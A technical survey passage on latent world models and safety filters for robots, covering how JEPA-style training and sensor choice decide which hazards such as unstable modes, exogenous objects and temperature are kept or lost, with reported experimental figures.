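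The illegal turns come from interference. The model represents thousands of intersections in a small part of its activations, so their encodings overlap. On unfamiliar trips, the signal for the current intersection weakens and the signal for a wrong one can override it. States at least 60 moves into the trip and at least 20 moves from the destination made up 0.1% of states in the training data and 5.4% of states visited in simulated trips. They accounted for 57.4% of the simulated trips that left the street network.

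The compression failures came mostly from hard continuations, not from the model splitting one intersection into two. In each of 146 pairs of histories that led to the same state, both histories gave the correct intersection, including in the 94 pairs that failed the test. When Beckmann and colleagues kept the histories fixed and moved the destination further away, compression fell from 0.983 to 0.167.

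Reinforcing the correct position signal after every move raised compression from 0.524 to 0.691 and success with detours from 63.1% to 71.9%, but many failures remained. An illegal turn is equally wrong for anyone following the model's directions whether the model lacks a map or has lost track of its position, though the two problems have different remedies. More training on long, unfamiliar trips might fix the tracking problem without changing what the model encodes.

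The arrangement of the encodings is also a problem for safety. Intersections with the same legal next moves have similar encodings, so when the model confuses them, its next move is usually still legal. Next-move accuracy therefore stays high, even though the confused states may have very different futures. The model can often recover by using its record of recent positions, unless it first makes an irreversible mistake.

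Experiments with chess models give stronger evidence that a model can contain a state without using it. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained 24 models and had an opponent choose legal moves that made an illegal reply as likely as possible. The models trained on the largest datasets made legal moves 99.75% to 99.98% of the time on ordinary test games, but the opponent drew illegal replies from all 24 models. Even the apparently robust model trained on 16 million human games failed in 86% of trials that began with 60 random legal moves.

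A separate readout recovered the board from the models' activations. In another attack, the opponent chose moves that made this readout as inaccurate as possible. When the models trained on the largest datasets then made illegal moves, more than 80% of those moves were also illegal on the recovered board. Training the models to encode the board explicitly hardly helped either.

Despite these results, the chess models may still use the board. Balogh and Jelasity read the final layer, whereas edits to the taxi model worked best in layer 11 of 48. The method of finding the encoding also mattered. Directions from a trained linear readout changed the taxi model's move in at most 59% of trials, compared with 93% for differences between averages. A readout may find information in a form the network doesn't use, even if the network uses the same information elsewhere.

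### What a new classifier learns from the model

The failure classifier in a latent safety filter also has to learn from a limited number of labels which latent states are dangerous. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) ran a related test in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*. They gave every state a random label of 0 or 1, trained a sequence model further on a small sample, and checked its predictions on new histories. They repeated this with many random labellings. If the model had learned to generalise by state, it would treat histories that lead to the same state alike and usually separate histories that lead to different states.

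A transformer trained to predict Othello moves and then given small samples of boards scored 0.62 at distinguishing boards, where 1 is perfect. An untrained transformer given the same samples scored 0.84. The trained models tended to give the same label to different boards with the same legal next moves. In another experiment, a transformer predicted planetary orbits almost perfectly. But when Vafa and colleagues trained it further to predict gravitational force, its predictions implied a different and wrong law for each sample of solar systems.

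If a robot's world model has the same tendency, a failure classifier trained on few examples could assign the same label to a doomed state and a safe one because both allow the same next actions. The experiment retrained the sequence model itself and used no camera images, so it doesn't directly test a latent safety filter.

The training objective can help. Teoh and colleagues retrained the random-walk taxi model with six passes through the data instead of one. Standard next-token training then reached a compression score of 0.65, and 85% of routes were valid when random detours replaced 75% of turns. Adding next-latent prediction raised these figures to 0.71 and 95%. Training the model to predict several tokens at once also gave 95% valid routes with detours but a compression score of only 0.64, so robustness to detours can improve without better compression. In a later comparison by Beckmann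 and colleagues, adding next-latent prediction raised from 81.9% to 94.8% the share of street connections that a linear readout could recover.

### How far a closed street resembles a hazard

In these experiments, an illegal turn represents a failure. Two intersections may allow the same turns now, even though a particular plan leads to a closed street from only one of them. A model that merges the two intersections will misjudge that plan, just as a model that merges the carts misjudges braking.

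But the taxi's origin and turns always determine where it is, so high scores on the taxi tests provide little evidence about hazards that the history doesn't reveal. For example, a cart's past positions and actions don't determine whether its brakes work, and the agent may never receive a sign that they are faulty.

The models can infer that a street is closed only from its absence in the training routes. This works for random walks because they use the open streets often. In shortest-path data, an unused street may be closed or just slow. Balogh and Jelasity note that training on good chess games likewise makes it hard to tell illegal moves from bad ones. Robot data have the same problem when a careful operator avoids an action.

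Legality is also a yes-or-no property, but many hazards depend on probability. Suppose a machine fails with probability 0.001 at each step. An automaton that lists what can happen includes this failure, but under the tests' threshold of 0.01, a model that predicts exactly 0.001 would be counted as ruling it out. Over a long run, failure becomes nearly certain, as with the leaking machine.

Finally, the detour tests always leave the taxi a route to its destination. They show whether a model can recover after an unexpected turn, but they include no case like that of the car already too close to the obstacle to steer away.

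## What do models trained to predict their own latent states leave out?

A JEPA predicts the output of its own encoder, so training can reduce the prediction error by removing information from the latent state. A taxi model differs because its training data fix the turns it has to predict. In theory and in small experiments, the information missing from the latent state has included the direction in which a physical system loses its balance, and events that matter to the agent but that its actions do not influence. Extra training losses can restore such information. A loss based on the agent's actions preserves information about what the agent can move, and a loss based on rewards preserves information about what affects the reward.

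### Training a JEPA without collapse

Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, describe a simple version of the training method. An encoder E turns each camera frame o_t into a latent state z_t of 192 numbers. A predictor P takes the latent states of recent frames and an action, and outputs a forecast of the next latent state. Training adjusts both networks to reduce

‖P(z_t, a_t) − E(o_{t+1})‖².

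The data are recorded frames and actions, without rewards or failure labels.

The target E(o_{t+1}) comes from the encoder being trained, so the loss is zero if both networks output the same vector for every input, which researchers call *collapse*. A model that predicts camera frames can't collapse this way, because the frames are given. Huang (2026) points out in *Your Probabilistic JEPA Is Secretly a Hidden Markov Model* that JEPA training matches latent targets and need not maximise the likelihood of any observation.

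To prevent collapse, Maes and colleagues add a second loss term called SIGReg (sketched isotropic Gaussian regularization). It projects a batch of latent states onto 1,024 random directions and measures how far each set of projections is from a standard normal distribution. For a range of frequencies ω, the test compares the average of e^{iωs} over the projections s with e^{−ω²/2}, its value for a standard normal. If the projections are standard normal in every direction, the latent states have an isotropic Gaussian distribution. A constant encoder does badly because its projections along each direction all fall on one point.

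SIGReg depends only on the distribution of the encoder's outputs. Suppose a scene contains two independent, normally distributed quantities, the speed of a car and the brightness of the sky, and the encoder has a single output. Keeping the speed and keeping the brightness give the same SIGReg score, so which one the encoder keeps depends on the prediction loss, which has no term for danger.

In practice such a model can retain a lot. In Push-T, a simulated task in which an agent pushes a block, a small network could recover the agent's position and the block's position and angle from the latent state, with correlations of at least 0.99. Maes and colleagues also measured how much the prediction error rose after an unexpected event. In three environments it rose significantly when objects jumped to random places. It rose less, and not significantly, when an object changed colour, as a warning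 lamp does when it lights up.

Distances between latent states can also track the wrong object. Zhu, Penachio and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models*, trained the same kind of model on a scene with two balls. One ball bounces around by itself, and the agent has to steer the other to a target without a collision. SIGReg had spread the latent states out well, but distances between them had a correlation of 0.40 with distances between positions of the bouncing ball and practically zero with those of the steered ball. The latent state may still have encoded the steered ball's position in directions that contribute little to the distance, but the planner relies on that distance, and planning failed. Zhu and colleagues improved planning by also training the latent state to reveal the positions of objects that someone has to choose.

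### An exact latent model of half a system

Consider a system with two state variables and one action:

x_u′ = 1.2 x_u + a,  x_s′ = 0.5 x_s + a.

If the agent does nothing, x_u grows by 20% per step and x_s halves. Suppose the encoder keeps only x_s, so that z = x_s. The latent model z′ = 0.5z + a is then exact for every state and action. SIGReg is also at its minimum if the training actions are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 0.75, because x_s then settles into a standard normal distribution (0.25 · 1 + 0.75 = 1). An encoder that discards x_u can therefore minimize both losses.

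Now let x_u start at 0.01 and x_s at 0. If the agent takes no action, z stays at 0, exactly as the model predicts, while x_u grows to 0.01 · 1.2⁴⁰ ≈ 14.7 in 40 steps.

Suppose the system fails when |x_u| exceeds 10 and actions lie between −1 and 1. Once x_u is above 5, it grows even under the strongest correction, because 1.2x_u − 1 > x_u. An idle agent passes this threshold at step 35 and fails at step 38. Since z contains nothing about x_u, each fiber contains both safe states and states from which failure is inevitable, and a latent safety filter receives the same input for all states in it.

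No controller that acts only on the latent state can bring the system to rest from every starting state. Two runs that start with the same x_s, but with x_u = 0 in one and x_u = 0.01 in the other, have equal latent states. The controller therefore takes the same action in both runs, and the next latent states are equal again. The gap in x_u grows by a factor of 1.2 at every step whatever the controller does, so the controller cannot bring both runs to rest.

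This argument is half of Lemma 1 by Toso, LeCun and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models*. The lemma covers linear systems x′ = Ax + Ba whose latent state is Fx, up to a constant. It assumes that a controller with access to the full state could stabilise the system and that the observations over time determine the state. Then a controller that uses only the history of latent states can bring the system to rest exactly when there is no non-zero vector v with

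Av = λv, |λ| ≥ 1 and Fv = 0.

Such a vector v is a *mode*, a direction in which the system scales by the factor λ at every step when no control is applied. Modes with |λ| < 1 decay without control, so an encoder can drop them. All others must affect the latent states. If they do, the controller can run a simulated copy of the system, correct the copy whenever its latent state differs from the real system's, and base its actions on the copy.

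The condition, called detectability in control theory, is easier to satisfy than it looks because the controller may use history. An encoder that keeps a cart's position but drops its speed can satisfy it, since successive positions reveal the speed. But when latent prediction is exact, z and the action determine the next z, so information missing from z never affects later latent states, and the controller can't recover it however much history it remembers.

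Lemma 2 proves that, for some unstable systems and data distributions, an encoder can drop every mode with |λ| ≥ 1 while minimizing both the prediction loss and SIGReg. It does not show that training usually produces such an encoder. The result also relies on the latent state having fewer dimensions than the system. If z had two dimensions in the example, a linear encoder that used only x_s could not produce a round two-dimensional cloud, so it would not minimize SIGReg.

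Realistic data make the omission more likely because people who record a system that can crash keep it close to balance, so the recordings contain little movement in the unstable direction. Toso and colleagues imitated this with a two-variable system whose modes scale by 1.25 and 0.85. Its starting positions varied 30 times as much along the stable mode as along the unstable one, and each recording lasted five steps. When the latent state was a single number, training with SIGReg produced a direction far from the unstable mode, and the resulting controller failed to stabilise the system.

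### Recovering the actions

An inverse dynamics loss trains the encoder to keep information about what the agent's actions change. *Sensorimotor World Models* (Ivashkov, Balestriero and Schölkopf, 2026) uses an extra network to predict the action a_t from the latent states z_t and z_{t+1}. If the encoder is constant, this network gets the same input every time, so its best prediction is the average action and its lowest possible error is the variance of the actions. The error can fall below that only if the latent states carry information, so the loss prevents complete collapse without SIGReg.

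Toso and colleagues use an *endpoint* version. Here the network D receives only the latent states at the start and end of H steps and has to recover all H actions between them:

average over k = 0, …, H − 1 of ‖D(z_t, z_{t+H})_k − a_{t+k}‖².

Their Theorem 1 concerns the *reachable subspace*, which contains every change that H actions can make to the state. If the loss is exactly zero, the encoder maps no non-zero vector in this subspace to zero. This holds when the system is linear, the encoder and D are linear up to a constant, and the recorded actions vary enough that, from almost every starting state, the action sequences in the data fill some open region of the space of possible sequences. A policy that always chooses the same action in the same state violates the last condition.

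The proof holds the starting state fixed, so the final latent state is a constant plus a linear function of the action sequence. If D recovers the actions exactly on an open region, that linear function must be invertible, so different action sequences lead to different final latent states. If the encoder erased a reachable change, the action sequence that produces it would lead to the same latent state as doing nothing, which is a contradiction.

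In the example above, a single step is not enough. The encoder that keeps only x_s recovers one action perfectly, since a = z′ − 0.5z. One action moves x_u and x_s by equal amounts, so the reachable subspace is the line x_u = x_s, and the theorem does not protect changes in x_u alone. Over two steps the final latent state is

z₂ = 0.25z₀ + 0.5a₀ + a₁,

which gives one equation for two unknown actions. The loss can reach zero only if the latent state has a second number, and then both variables survive.

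If each action consists of m numbers, recovering H actions exactly requires at least mH latent dimensions, and mH cannot exceed the number n of state variables. For a system with a one-number action that can influence every mode, linear algebra shows that the reachable subspace contains an unstable mode only when H is at least n. The guarantee then covers unstable modes only if the latent state has at least as many dimensions as the physical state. With fewer, the loss cannot reach zero and the theorem does not apply.

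Toso and colleagues therefore treat the loss as a soft incentive, and their Theorem 2 gives a reason to expect it to help. As H grows, the directions in which the actions move the state most converge to the unstable ones. In the example, ten independent random actions with variance 1 produce a variance of about 85 in x_u and only 1.3 in x_s. A large effect is easier to recover from a noisy latent state, but without noise its size makes no difference. If the latent state is a single number, a linear decoder recovers the same share of the variance in the actions, 1/H, whether that number is x_u or x_s.

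### CartPole and Walker2D

The main test of the endpoint loss used CartPole, in which a cart has to keep a pole upright. Toso and colleagues linearised each trained latent model around the upright position and computed the standard optimal feedback controller for the linearised model. They also tried two planners that search for good action sequences in the full latent model and replan repeatedly. One samples many sequences, and the other improves a sequence by following gradients.

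| Training | Linear feedback | Planning by sampling | Planning by gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step prediction, SIGReg | 0% | 100% | 90% |
| Multi-step prediction, SIGReg | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| One-step prediction, endpoint loss | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Multi-step prediction, endpoint loss, SIGReg | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Each figure is the success rate over ten trials with one trained model. The contrast under linear feedback is as large as possible. But the planners also act on the latent state alone, and by the reasoning of Lemma 1 they could not have balanced the pole if the latent state lacked the direction in which the pole falls. The SIGReg models must therefore have retained that direction, but they lacked an accurate linear model of the motion near the upright position. Toso and colleagues likewise conclude that these models kept enough information for replanning.

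CartPole therefore doesn't demonstrate the omission that Lemma 2 describes. There was little reason to expect it, since the encoder received the four physical state variables along with the images and had 192 latent dimensions to store them. Theorem 1 also doesn't explain why the endpoint loss succeeded. The training windows contained three actions and the system has four state variables, so even perfect recovery would not have covered the unstable mode.

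The choice of predictor also mattered in further tests. When the models received only the physical state, linear feedback with the endpoint loss succeeded in 80% of trials with a transformer predictor and in none with a simpler network. With iBOT, a frozen image encoder from an earlier project, the endpoint loss gave 100% success after multi-step training but 0% after one-step training. No variant produced a working linear controller with DINOv2, another frozen encoder. DINOv2 magnified small movements of the cart and pole more than 20-fold, which made the upright position hard to represent as a point of rest.

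The results for Walker2D, a simulated two-legged robot, are stronger evidence because the sampling-based planner also failed there. With the SIGReg models, the robot could not walk, moving forward an average of 0.06 metres with one-step prediction and 0.66 metres with multi-step prediction. With one-step prediction and the endpoint loss, it covered 9.15 metres, compared with 14.43 metres for a planner that used the true simulator. These are averages over ten trials, and the planner started its search from actions suggested by a trained walking policy. The experiment does not distinguish a fault in the encoder from a fault in the predictor.

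### Events outside the agent's control

If a loss only requires latent states to preserve what actions change, the model can discard everything else. Ivashkov and colleagues showed this with coloured dots on a white canvas. When the agent controlled one dot and another moved randomly, the latent states varied in only two significant dimensions, which matched the controlled dot's position. In all four arrangements they tried, the number of significant dimensions equalled the number of ways the agent could move things. They count this as an advantage because the random dot was a distraction, but the same filtering would be dangerous if the dot were a pedestrian.

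*CF-JEPA* (Byrd, Wright and Ha, 2026) stores the two kinds of information separately. Training requires 128 of the 192 latent dimensions to reveal the action and penalises the other 64 for revealing it. The planner uses only the first 128, the controllable part, which helps when the image contains irrelevant clutter. On Reacher, a task with a two-jointed arm, the model reached the goal in 48% of trials when two coloured rectangles were added at the edges of the image, compared with 7% for the method of Maes and colleagues and 10% for that of Ivashkov and colleagues. Without the rectangles, it reached the goal in 61% of trials, compared with 86% for Maes and colleagues' method.

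Byrd and colleagues note that their method cannot handle things that interfere directly with the task, such as an object that blocks the view. A pedestrian would belong in the uncontrollable part, which the planner ignores. A separate safety monitor could read that part, but no term in the loss guarantees that it will represent the pedestrian.

Pendharkar (2026), in *Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features*, examined this case in isolation. Each image shows a moving, fully predictable background and a small patch in one corner that is either on or off. The study varies two properties of the patch independently. The patch is controllable if the agent's actions change it and exogenous if they do not. It is relevant if it determines the reward, which is 1 when the agent's action matches the patch and 0 otherwise. The study can also change how predictable an exogenous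 patch is, without changing its relevance, by setting the probability that it stays the same from one step to the next. In the main experiments this probability is 0.5, so the patch's current state does not help predict its next one.

After training, a linear readout tried to recover the patch from the latent state. Guessing gives 0.50.

| Patch | Plain JEPA | JEPA with a controllability loss | JEPA with rewards | Pixel reconstruction |
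|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controllable, relevant | 0.51 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Controllable, irrelevant | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 1.00 |
| Exogenous, irrelevant | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 1.00 |
| Exogenous, relevant | 0.52 | 0.52 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The bottom row matters most for hazards. Without rewards, all four JEPA variants scored 0.51 or 0.52 on the exogenous, relevant patch in the main comparison, although a linear readout of a reconstruction model recovered it perfectly. The latent states had not collapsed, since they varied in about 40 effective dimensions. When Pendharkar enlarged the latent state from 16 to 1,024 dimensions, the plain JEPA's accuracy rose only from 0.51 to 0.56.

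An inverse dynamics loss also scored 0.52 when the training actions were random. The actions did not depend on the exogenous patch or change anything in the image, so the latent states could not help to recover them. When the actions came from a policy that usually matched the patch, accuracy rose to 1.00, because the patch was the only clue to the action. This improvement may not carry over to robots. If a driver brakes for a pedestrian, successive frames show the car slowing down, so a network can recover the braking action without any information about the pedestrian.

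### A coin flip is not a lasting hazard

Most dangers persist, as brake failure does, but the patch's current value does not help predict its next value, so it affects the reward at only one step. In a second environment, Pendharkar found that the plain JEPA's accuracy was 0.61 when the patch was a coin flip and 1.00 when it never changed. The perfect score is informative only if the data contain runs with both values of the patch, since any readout would score 1.00 if the patch had the same value in every run. Taken at face value, the result suggests that a JEPA may well retain a hazard with a lasting visible sign, such as a warning lamp that stays lit. It does not directly apply to the cart's lamp, which is visible in only one frame even though the underlying fault persists.

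Unpredictability also can't fully explain what these models leave out. When the agent's actions control the patch, a predictor that receives the action as an input could predict the patch exactly. Yet the action-conditioned JEPA scored only 0.51 on controllable patches. A model that drops the patch can also predict its own latent states perfectly, and the moving background probably provides enough variety to satisfy the regularizer. By that reasoning, a model could also drop a constant patch without increasing its training loss, so details of the training must also affect what the model keeps.

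### Controllability and relevance

The remedies in these studies select information by different criteria. In Pendharkar's table, the reward loss keeps both relevant patches and drops both irrelevant ones, whereas the controllability loss tends to keep the patches that the agent can change, whether or not they are relevant. The controllability loss's score of 0.67 is weak evidence because it averages one training run that reached 1.00 and two that stayed near chance. Ivashkov and colleagues' experiment with dots shows the same tendency more clearly.

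Selecting by controllability makes sense for a robot that must keep its balance, because its lean and speed respond to its actions and the method needs no labels. But the loss also uses capacity on harmless things the robot can move, and it can miss a falling crate that the robot must avoid but cannot influence. Selecting by relevance captures the crate as long as the reward depends on it. If the reward ignores collisions, as with the warehouse robot, a worker's position counts as irrelevant.

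Pendharkar reports that rewards for 2% of the 20,000 training steps, or 400 labels, are enough. Average accuracy was then 0.77, just above the study's threshold of 0.75, so the readout was still wrong almost one time in four. With 5% of steps labelled, accuracy reached 1.00. These labels are unusually informative because an action and its reward together reveal the patch exactly. If the labels instead recorded an accident that happens in one step out of 10,000, a random 400 of them would have a 96% chance of containing no accident.

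Neither Pendharkar nor Toso and colleagues trained a model with both kinds of loss, so their results do not show whether one latent state could serve both purposes without conflict. The environments are also tiny (Pendharkar's images are at most 32 pixels wide), and Pendharkar explicitly makes no claim about how often large pretrained models fail this way.

### A case in which nothing goes missing

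LeJEPA combines SIGReg with a loss that pulls together the latent states of related images, such as successive video frames. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero) proves that, under certain conditions, this training recovers every hidden quantity behind the images. This result seems to contradict the points above.

It assumes a world with n independent quantities, each with a standard normal distribution. Each quantity s changes according to

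s′ = ρs + √(1 − ρ²) · η,

where η is fresh normal noise and ρ, between 0 and 1, is the same for all quantities. An unknown function, which may be highly nonlinear, turns them into an image. The encoder has exactly n outputs, and their distribution is exactly a standard Gaussian. The average squared distance between successive latent states is then at least 2(1 − ρ)n. An encoder reaches this minimum only if its output is a rotation or reflection of the true quantities, so nothing is lost.

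The reason is that nonlinear functions of the quantities make successive latent states less alike than linear ones do. For an output with variance 1, the average squared distance between successive values is 2 minus twice their correlation. A linear function of the quantities has correlation ρ, a purely quadratic one at most ρ² and a purely cubic one at most ρ³. With ρ = 0.9, these are 0.9, 0.81 and 0.73, so the linear function gives the smallest distance. The theorem's converse is that, within a broad class of worlds, only Gaussian quantities give this guarantee.

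The theorem's assumptions exclude the failures described above. An encoder with as many outputs as quantities can keep them all. Klindt and colleagues note that if it has fewer outputs, the Gaussian condition does not determine which quantities it keeps. In their calculation for an encoder with one output, keeping a quantity adds 2(1 − ρ) to the loss, so the loss is lowest when the encoder keeps the most persistent quantity. A slowly changing sky with ρ = 0.99 adds 0.02, while a pedestrian's movements with ρ = 0.5 add 1. A coin flip, like Pendharkar's patch, has a correlation of zero and adds as much as pure noise. The theorem also requires a distribution that stays the same over time, which rules out a mode that grows, and the world it describes contains no actions.

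Klindt and colleagues tested how much the assumptions matter on Reacher, whose arm has two joint angles. When they drew the angles from the Gaussian process in the theorem, a linear function of the angles explained up to 95% of the variation in the latent state. On recorded movements of a trained policy, it never explained more than about half. Which joint was easier to recover from the latent state depended on the spacing of the training frames. With pairs of neighbouring frames, a linear readout recovered the first joint moderately well (R² = 0.71) and the second not at all. With frames 16 steps apart, it recovered the second joint better than the first (R² = 0.87 against 0.63).

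They recommend collecting data by something close to a random walk instead of goal-directed behaviour. Following that advice on an unstable or dangerous machine would lead to the failures that the operators want to avoid.

### Bisimulation without rewards

Bisimulation offers another way to select what a JEPA keeps, since it merges states only if their futures match. Toso, Shadunts and colleagues (2026), in *JEPA-Bisim*, add a small encoder on top of a frozen image encoder such as DINOv2. For two recorded situations with latent states w and w′ and actions a and a′, training moves the distance ‖w − w′‖ towards

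γ ‖T(w, a) − T(w′, a′)‖,

where T is the learned latent model and γ is a discount below 1. They leave out the usual reward term because JEPA data contain no rewards and because the model should work for many tasks.

Without the reward term, the metric collapses just as it does when all rewards are equal, so a constant encoder satisfies the new loss perfectly. Toso, Shadunts and colleagues acknowledge this and add a term that keeps the latent states spread out, mainly in directions that the background does not dominate. What the model retains therefore depends on that term and the prediction loss, and neither contains information about failure.

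Their experiments measure whether the model ignores what it should. In a maze, background changes and moving dots reduced the success rate of DINO-WM, an earlier model built on the same image encoder, by 21.5% on average, while the new model's success rate did not fall on average. On Push-T with 1,000 training samples, the average reduction was 47.6% for DINO-WM and 7.8% for the new model, although the new model started from a lower success rate (0.36 against 0.48). The moving dots could not collide with the agent or otherwise affect it, so these tests contain no exogenous hazard that the model should represent.

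Adding a failure label, as in the reward-free metric that Delgrange and colleagues describe, would train the model to preserve information about failure, though only for the recorded policy. But if the image encoder is frozen, no added loss can restore details that the encoder has discarded.

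## What if the sensors do not reveal the hazard?

A colour camera cannot measure the temperature of wax in a pan or show whether an opaque bottle contains rice. If nothing in the agent's history depends on the hazard, no encoder or training loss can put information about the hazard into the latent state. *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) tested latent safety filters on both problems and found that a filter may learn to avoid seeing a failure without preventing it.

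### Missing from the observation or lost in the encoder

Even if the history contains a trace of the hazard, the encoder may drop it. A better encoder can help only in that case. A third cause, given in the survey *Towards Safe World Models* by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), is that the model combines successive observations badly.

To tell these cases apart, an engineer has to estimate what the raw observations contain. Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026) did this in *What Can Latent World Models Know?*, using a simulation where a robot finger pushes objects that look identical but differ in mass, drag and stiffness. They first trained a network to predict the true stiffness from 16 steps of sensor data, to see how well the data reveal it. They then trained JEPA world models without the stiffness values and tried to read the stiffness from the models' internal states. In the table, a score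 of 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

| Network | Inputs | Trained to predict | Stiffness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised network | Camera, finger motion, touch | Stiffness | 0.78 |
| World model | Camera, finger motion, touch | Its own latent states | −0.01 |
| World model | Camera, finger motion, touch | Its own latent states, finger motion, touch | 0.50 |
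| World model | Camera | Its own latent states, touch | 0.43 |

The supervised network recovered the stiffness from the same sensor data, so the loss in the second row occurs inside the model. Stiffness barely affects how the object moves, so retaining it does little to improve the predictions of a model that predicts only its own latent states.

It is harder to prove that a sensor misses something, because one failed attempt to recover a quantity doesn't prove that the observations lack it. The supervised network scored −0.03 when it received only the object's path, extracted from the camera images. The world model in the last row also had only the camera but reached 0.43, probably because full images also show how the finger moves on contact.

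### What remembering can recover

It takes at least two camera frames to show a car's speed. *Provable Reinforcement Learning with a Short-Term Memory* (2022) calls a system *m-step decodable* if the last m observations and the actions between them determine the state. The cart with the warning lamp is not m-step decodable for any fixed m, because the lamp is visible only in the first frame and the ride can last any number of steps.

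Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025), in *To Distill or Decide?*, found signs that exact decodability is too strict even for simulated walking robots. They propose a *decodability error*, the average probability that the most likely state given the history is the wrong one. This average can be misleading for rare hazards. If the lamp is broken and one cart in 10,000 has failed brakes, the best guess is always "working brakes". The error is only 0.0001, even though the history reveals nothing about the brakes.

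How much a history reveals also depends on what happened in it. In the simulation by Tan and colleagues, the supervised network recovered drag from camera data with a score of 0.99 when the object was gliding freely, but only 0.14 when the finger was mostly touching it. An agent can therefore act to create evidence. In *IMPULSE* (Jin and Chou, 2026), a simulated agent gave each object three test pushes and stored the response as eight numbers. On 512 new objects, this memory reduced the error of one-second forecasts by about 12%. An agent can only use such tests when they are safe and possible; the rolling cart, for example, cannot try its brakes early.

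An agent can sometimes stay safe without identifying the hidden state. *Solving Partially Observable Safety Games via Symbolic Memory Abstractions* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a robot moves towards a wall with two doors, one at heights 0 to 1 and the other at 2 to 3. The robot measures its height only once, with a beacon that reads either exactly 1 too high or exactly 1 too low, and it never learns which. It stores the reading as w and adds every later change in height, so its true height is always w − 1 or w + 1. If it steers w to 1.5, its true height is 0.5 or 2.5, and there is a door at both heights.

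No strategy without memory can guarantee a safe crossing, and the robot must also remember the right information. If it remembered only that its height is between w − 1 and w + 1, it could not prove that crossing is safe, because that range includes the wall between the doors.

Stored information can also become outdated. Wang and colleagues give the example of a remembered object that has moved while the agent wasn't observing it. *Mitigating Partial Observability in Sequential Decision Processes via the Lambda Discrepancy* (2024) offers a test that detects when an agent needs memory, but not what it should remember. The test compares two ways of estimating future reward, so it can miss a hazard that does not affect the reward.

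### Wax on a hot plate

Kim and colleagues distinguish two ways poor observations can make a filter unreliable. In an *estimation gap*, the latent state does not show whether the system is violating the safety constraint now. In a *prediction gap*, the latent state shows a failure once it has happened but gives too little warning beforehand.

Their wax experiment tests an estimation gap. A robot arm holds a pan of wax over a hot plate and can only raise or lower it. The wax counts as overheated when its average brightness in an infrared image exceeds 0.75, or about 72°C according to the 2026 version of the paper (the first version gives 77°C). Colour images give only a weak clue to overheating, which is that some of the wax has usually melted visibly by then. The training data were 180 recordings of a person operating the arm.

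One filter used a world model trained on colour images, and another used a model that also received infrared images. In each of 20 trials per filter, the task policy held the pan on the plate, so the filter had to lift it. The filter with infrared did so every time, while the colour-only filter failed in 85% of trials.

The camera-only filter often intervened in time, at an average brightness of 0.59, below the limit of 0.75. It had learned to detect the problem, but its fallback policy had not learned how to correct it and usually left the pan where it was.

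In one simulation, a vehicle heats up on a hot disk and fails if its heat exceeds 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. The camera shows overheating only after the vehicle has left the disk. The filter drives the vehicle off the disk in time when it has infrared, but with the camera alone it keeps the vehicle there until it overheats. Staying appears safer because the camera-only model predicts that leaving the disk may reveal a burnt vehicle, while staying never will.

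A longer memory might have helped, because the time the vehicle spends on the disk after cooling to zero determines its heat. But Kim and colleagues trained the filters on latent states built from five frames, which cover less than two seconds of the wax recordings. The results therefore do not show how well a camera-only filter could do if it learned from the whole heating process.

### Measuring what an observation reveals

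To detect an estimation gap before deployment, Kim and colleagues use *mutual information*, the amount by which an observation X reduces uncertainty about the safety label Y:

I(Y; X) = H(Y) − H(Y | X).

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label before the observation, and H(Y | X) is the average uncertainty after it. Dividing the mutual information I(Y; X) by H(Y) gives a share between 0, when the observation carries no information about the label, and 1, when it determines the label. Since H(Y | X) is hard to compute, the method replaces it with the log loss, on new data, of a simple classifier trained on the encoder's output. In expectation this loss is never smaller than H(Y | X), so the method estimates a lower bound on the mutual information.

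| Task and measure | Colour camera | Infrared camera |
|---|---|---|
| Wax, share of uncertainty removed | 0.221 | 0.801 |
| Wax, classification accuracy | 0.870 | 0.969 |
| Vehicle, share of uncertainty removed | 0.182 | 0.909 |
| Vehicle, classification accuracy | 0.864 | 0.982 |

The colour camera is almost as accurate as the infrared one, but high accuracy is easy to achieve when failures are rare. In a related test on the wax data, only about 10% of samples were unsafe, so a classifier that always answered "safe" would be right 90% of the time while providing no information. If the data behind the table had a similar mix, the colour camera's accuracy of 0.870 would be worse than that classifier's. Averaging the accuracy on safe samples with the accuracy on unsafe samples partly corrects for this. For the vehicle, this average is 0.738 for the colour camera and 0.966 for the infrared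 one.

The wax figures come from only four test recordings. The classifier also uses the encoder's output, not the raw image, so a low value could mean that the encoder discarded information the camera had captured. The measure can indicate that a filter lacks information, but not whether the filter needs a new sensor or a better encoder.

### Rice in an opaque bottle

The second experiment tests a prediction gap. A robot arm tilts an opaque bottle that is either filled with rice or empty. The camera can show rice on the table after a spill, but it can't show beforehand whether the bottle contains any. A second world model also receives images from a touch sensor, which help distinguish a filled bottle from an empty one. Before the arm carries out a planned sequence of actions, the filter predicts the result and stops the arm if the predicted probability of a spill is too high.

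Kim and colleagues had the arm tilt a filled bottle 50 times and compared the models' forecasts with the actual spills. The camera-only model often failed to predict the spill. For many of the action sequences that caused a spill, it predicted a lower spill probability than the model with touch did.

This weakness barely showed in the average scores. On general test data, the two models had F1 scores of 0.988 and 0.991. F1 combines false positives and false negatives into one number with a maximum of 1. The models disagreed on only about 1% of samples, but the model with touch was right on three quarters of those. Mutual information between the current observation and the current label would not reveal the problem either, because the camera shows a spill once it has happened.

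### An extra sensor during training

Kim and colleagues then trained a third wax model to reconstruct both the colour and the infrared images from colour images alone, so the infrared camera was needed only during training. With the resulting filter, the robot lifted the pan in all 20 trials, compared with 3 of 20 with the ordinary camera-only filter.

Even after the extra training, the colour camera revealed little about temperature, and the encoder's output still removed only 15% of the uncertainty. The filter also intervened earlier and less consistently than the one with infrared. It intervened at an average brightness of 0.52 instead of 0.70, while the limit was 0.75, so the robot often interrupted its task sooner than necessary.

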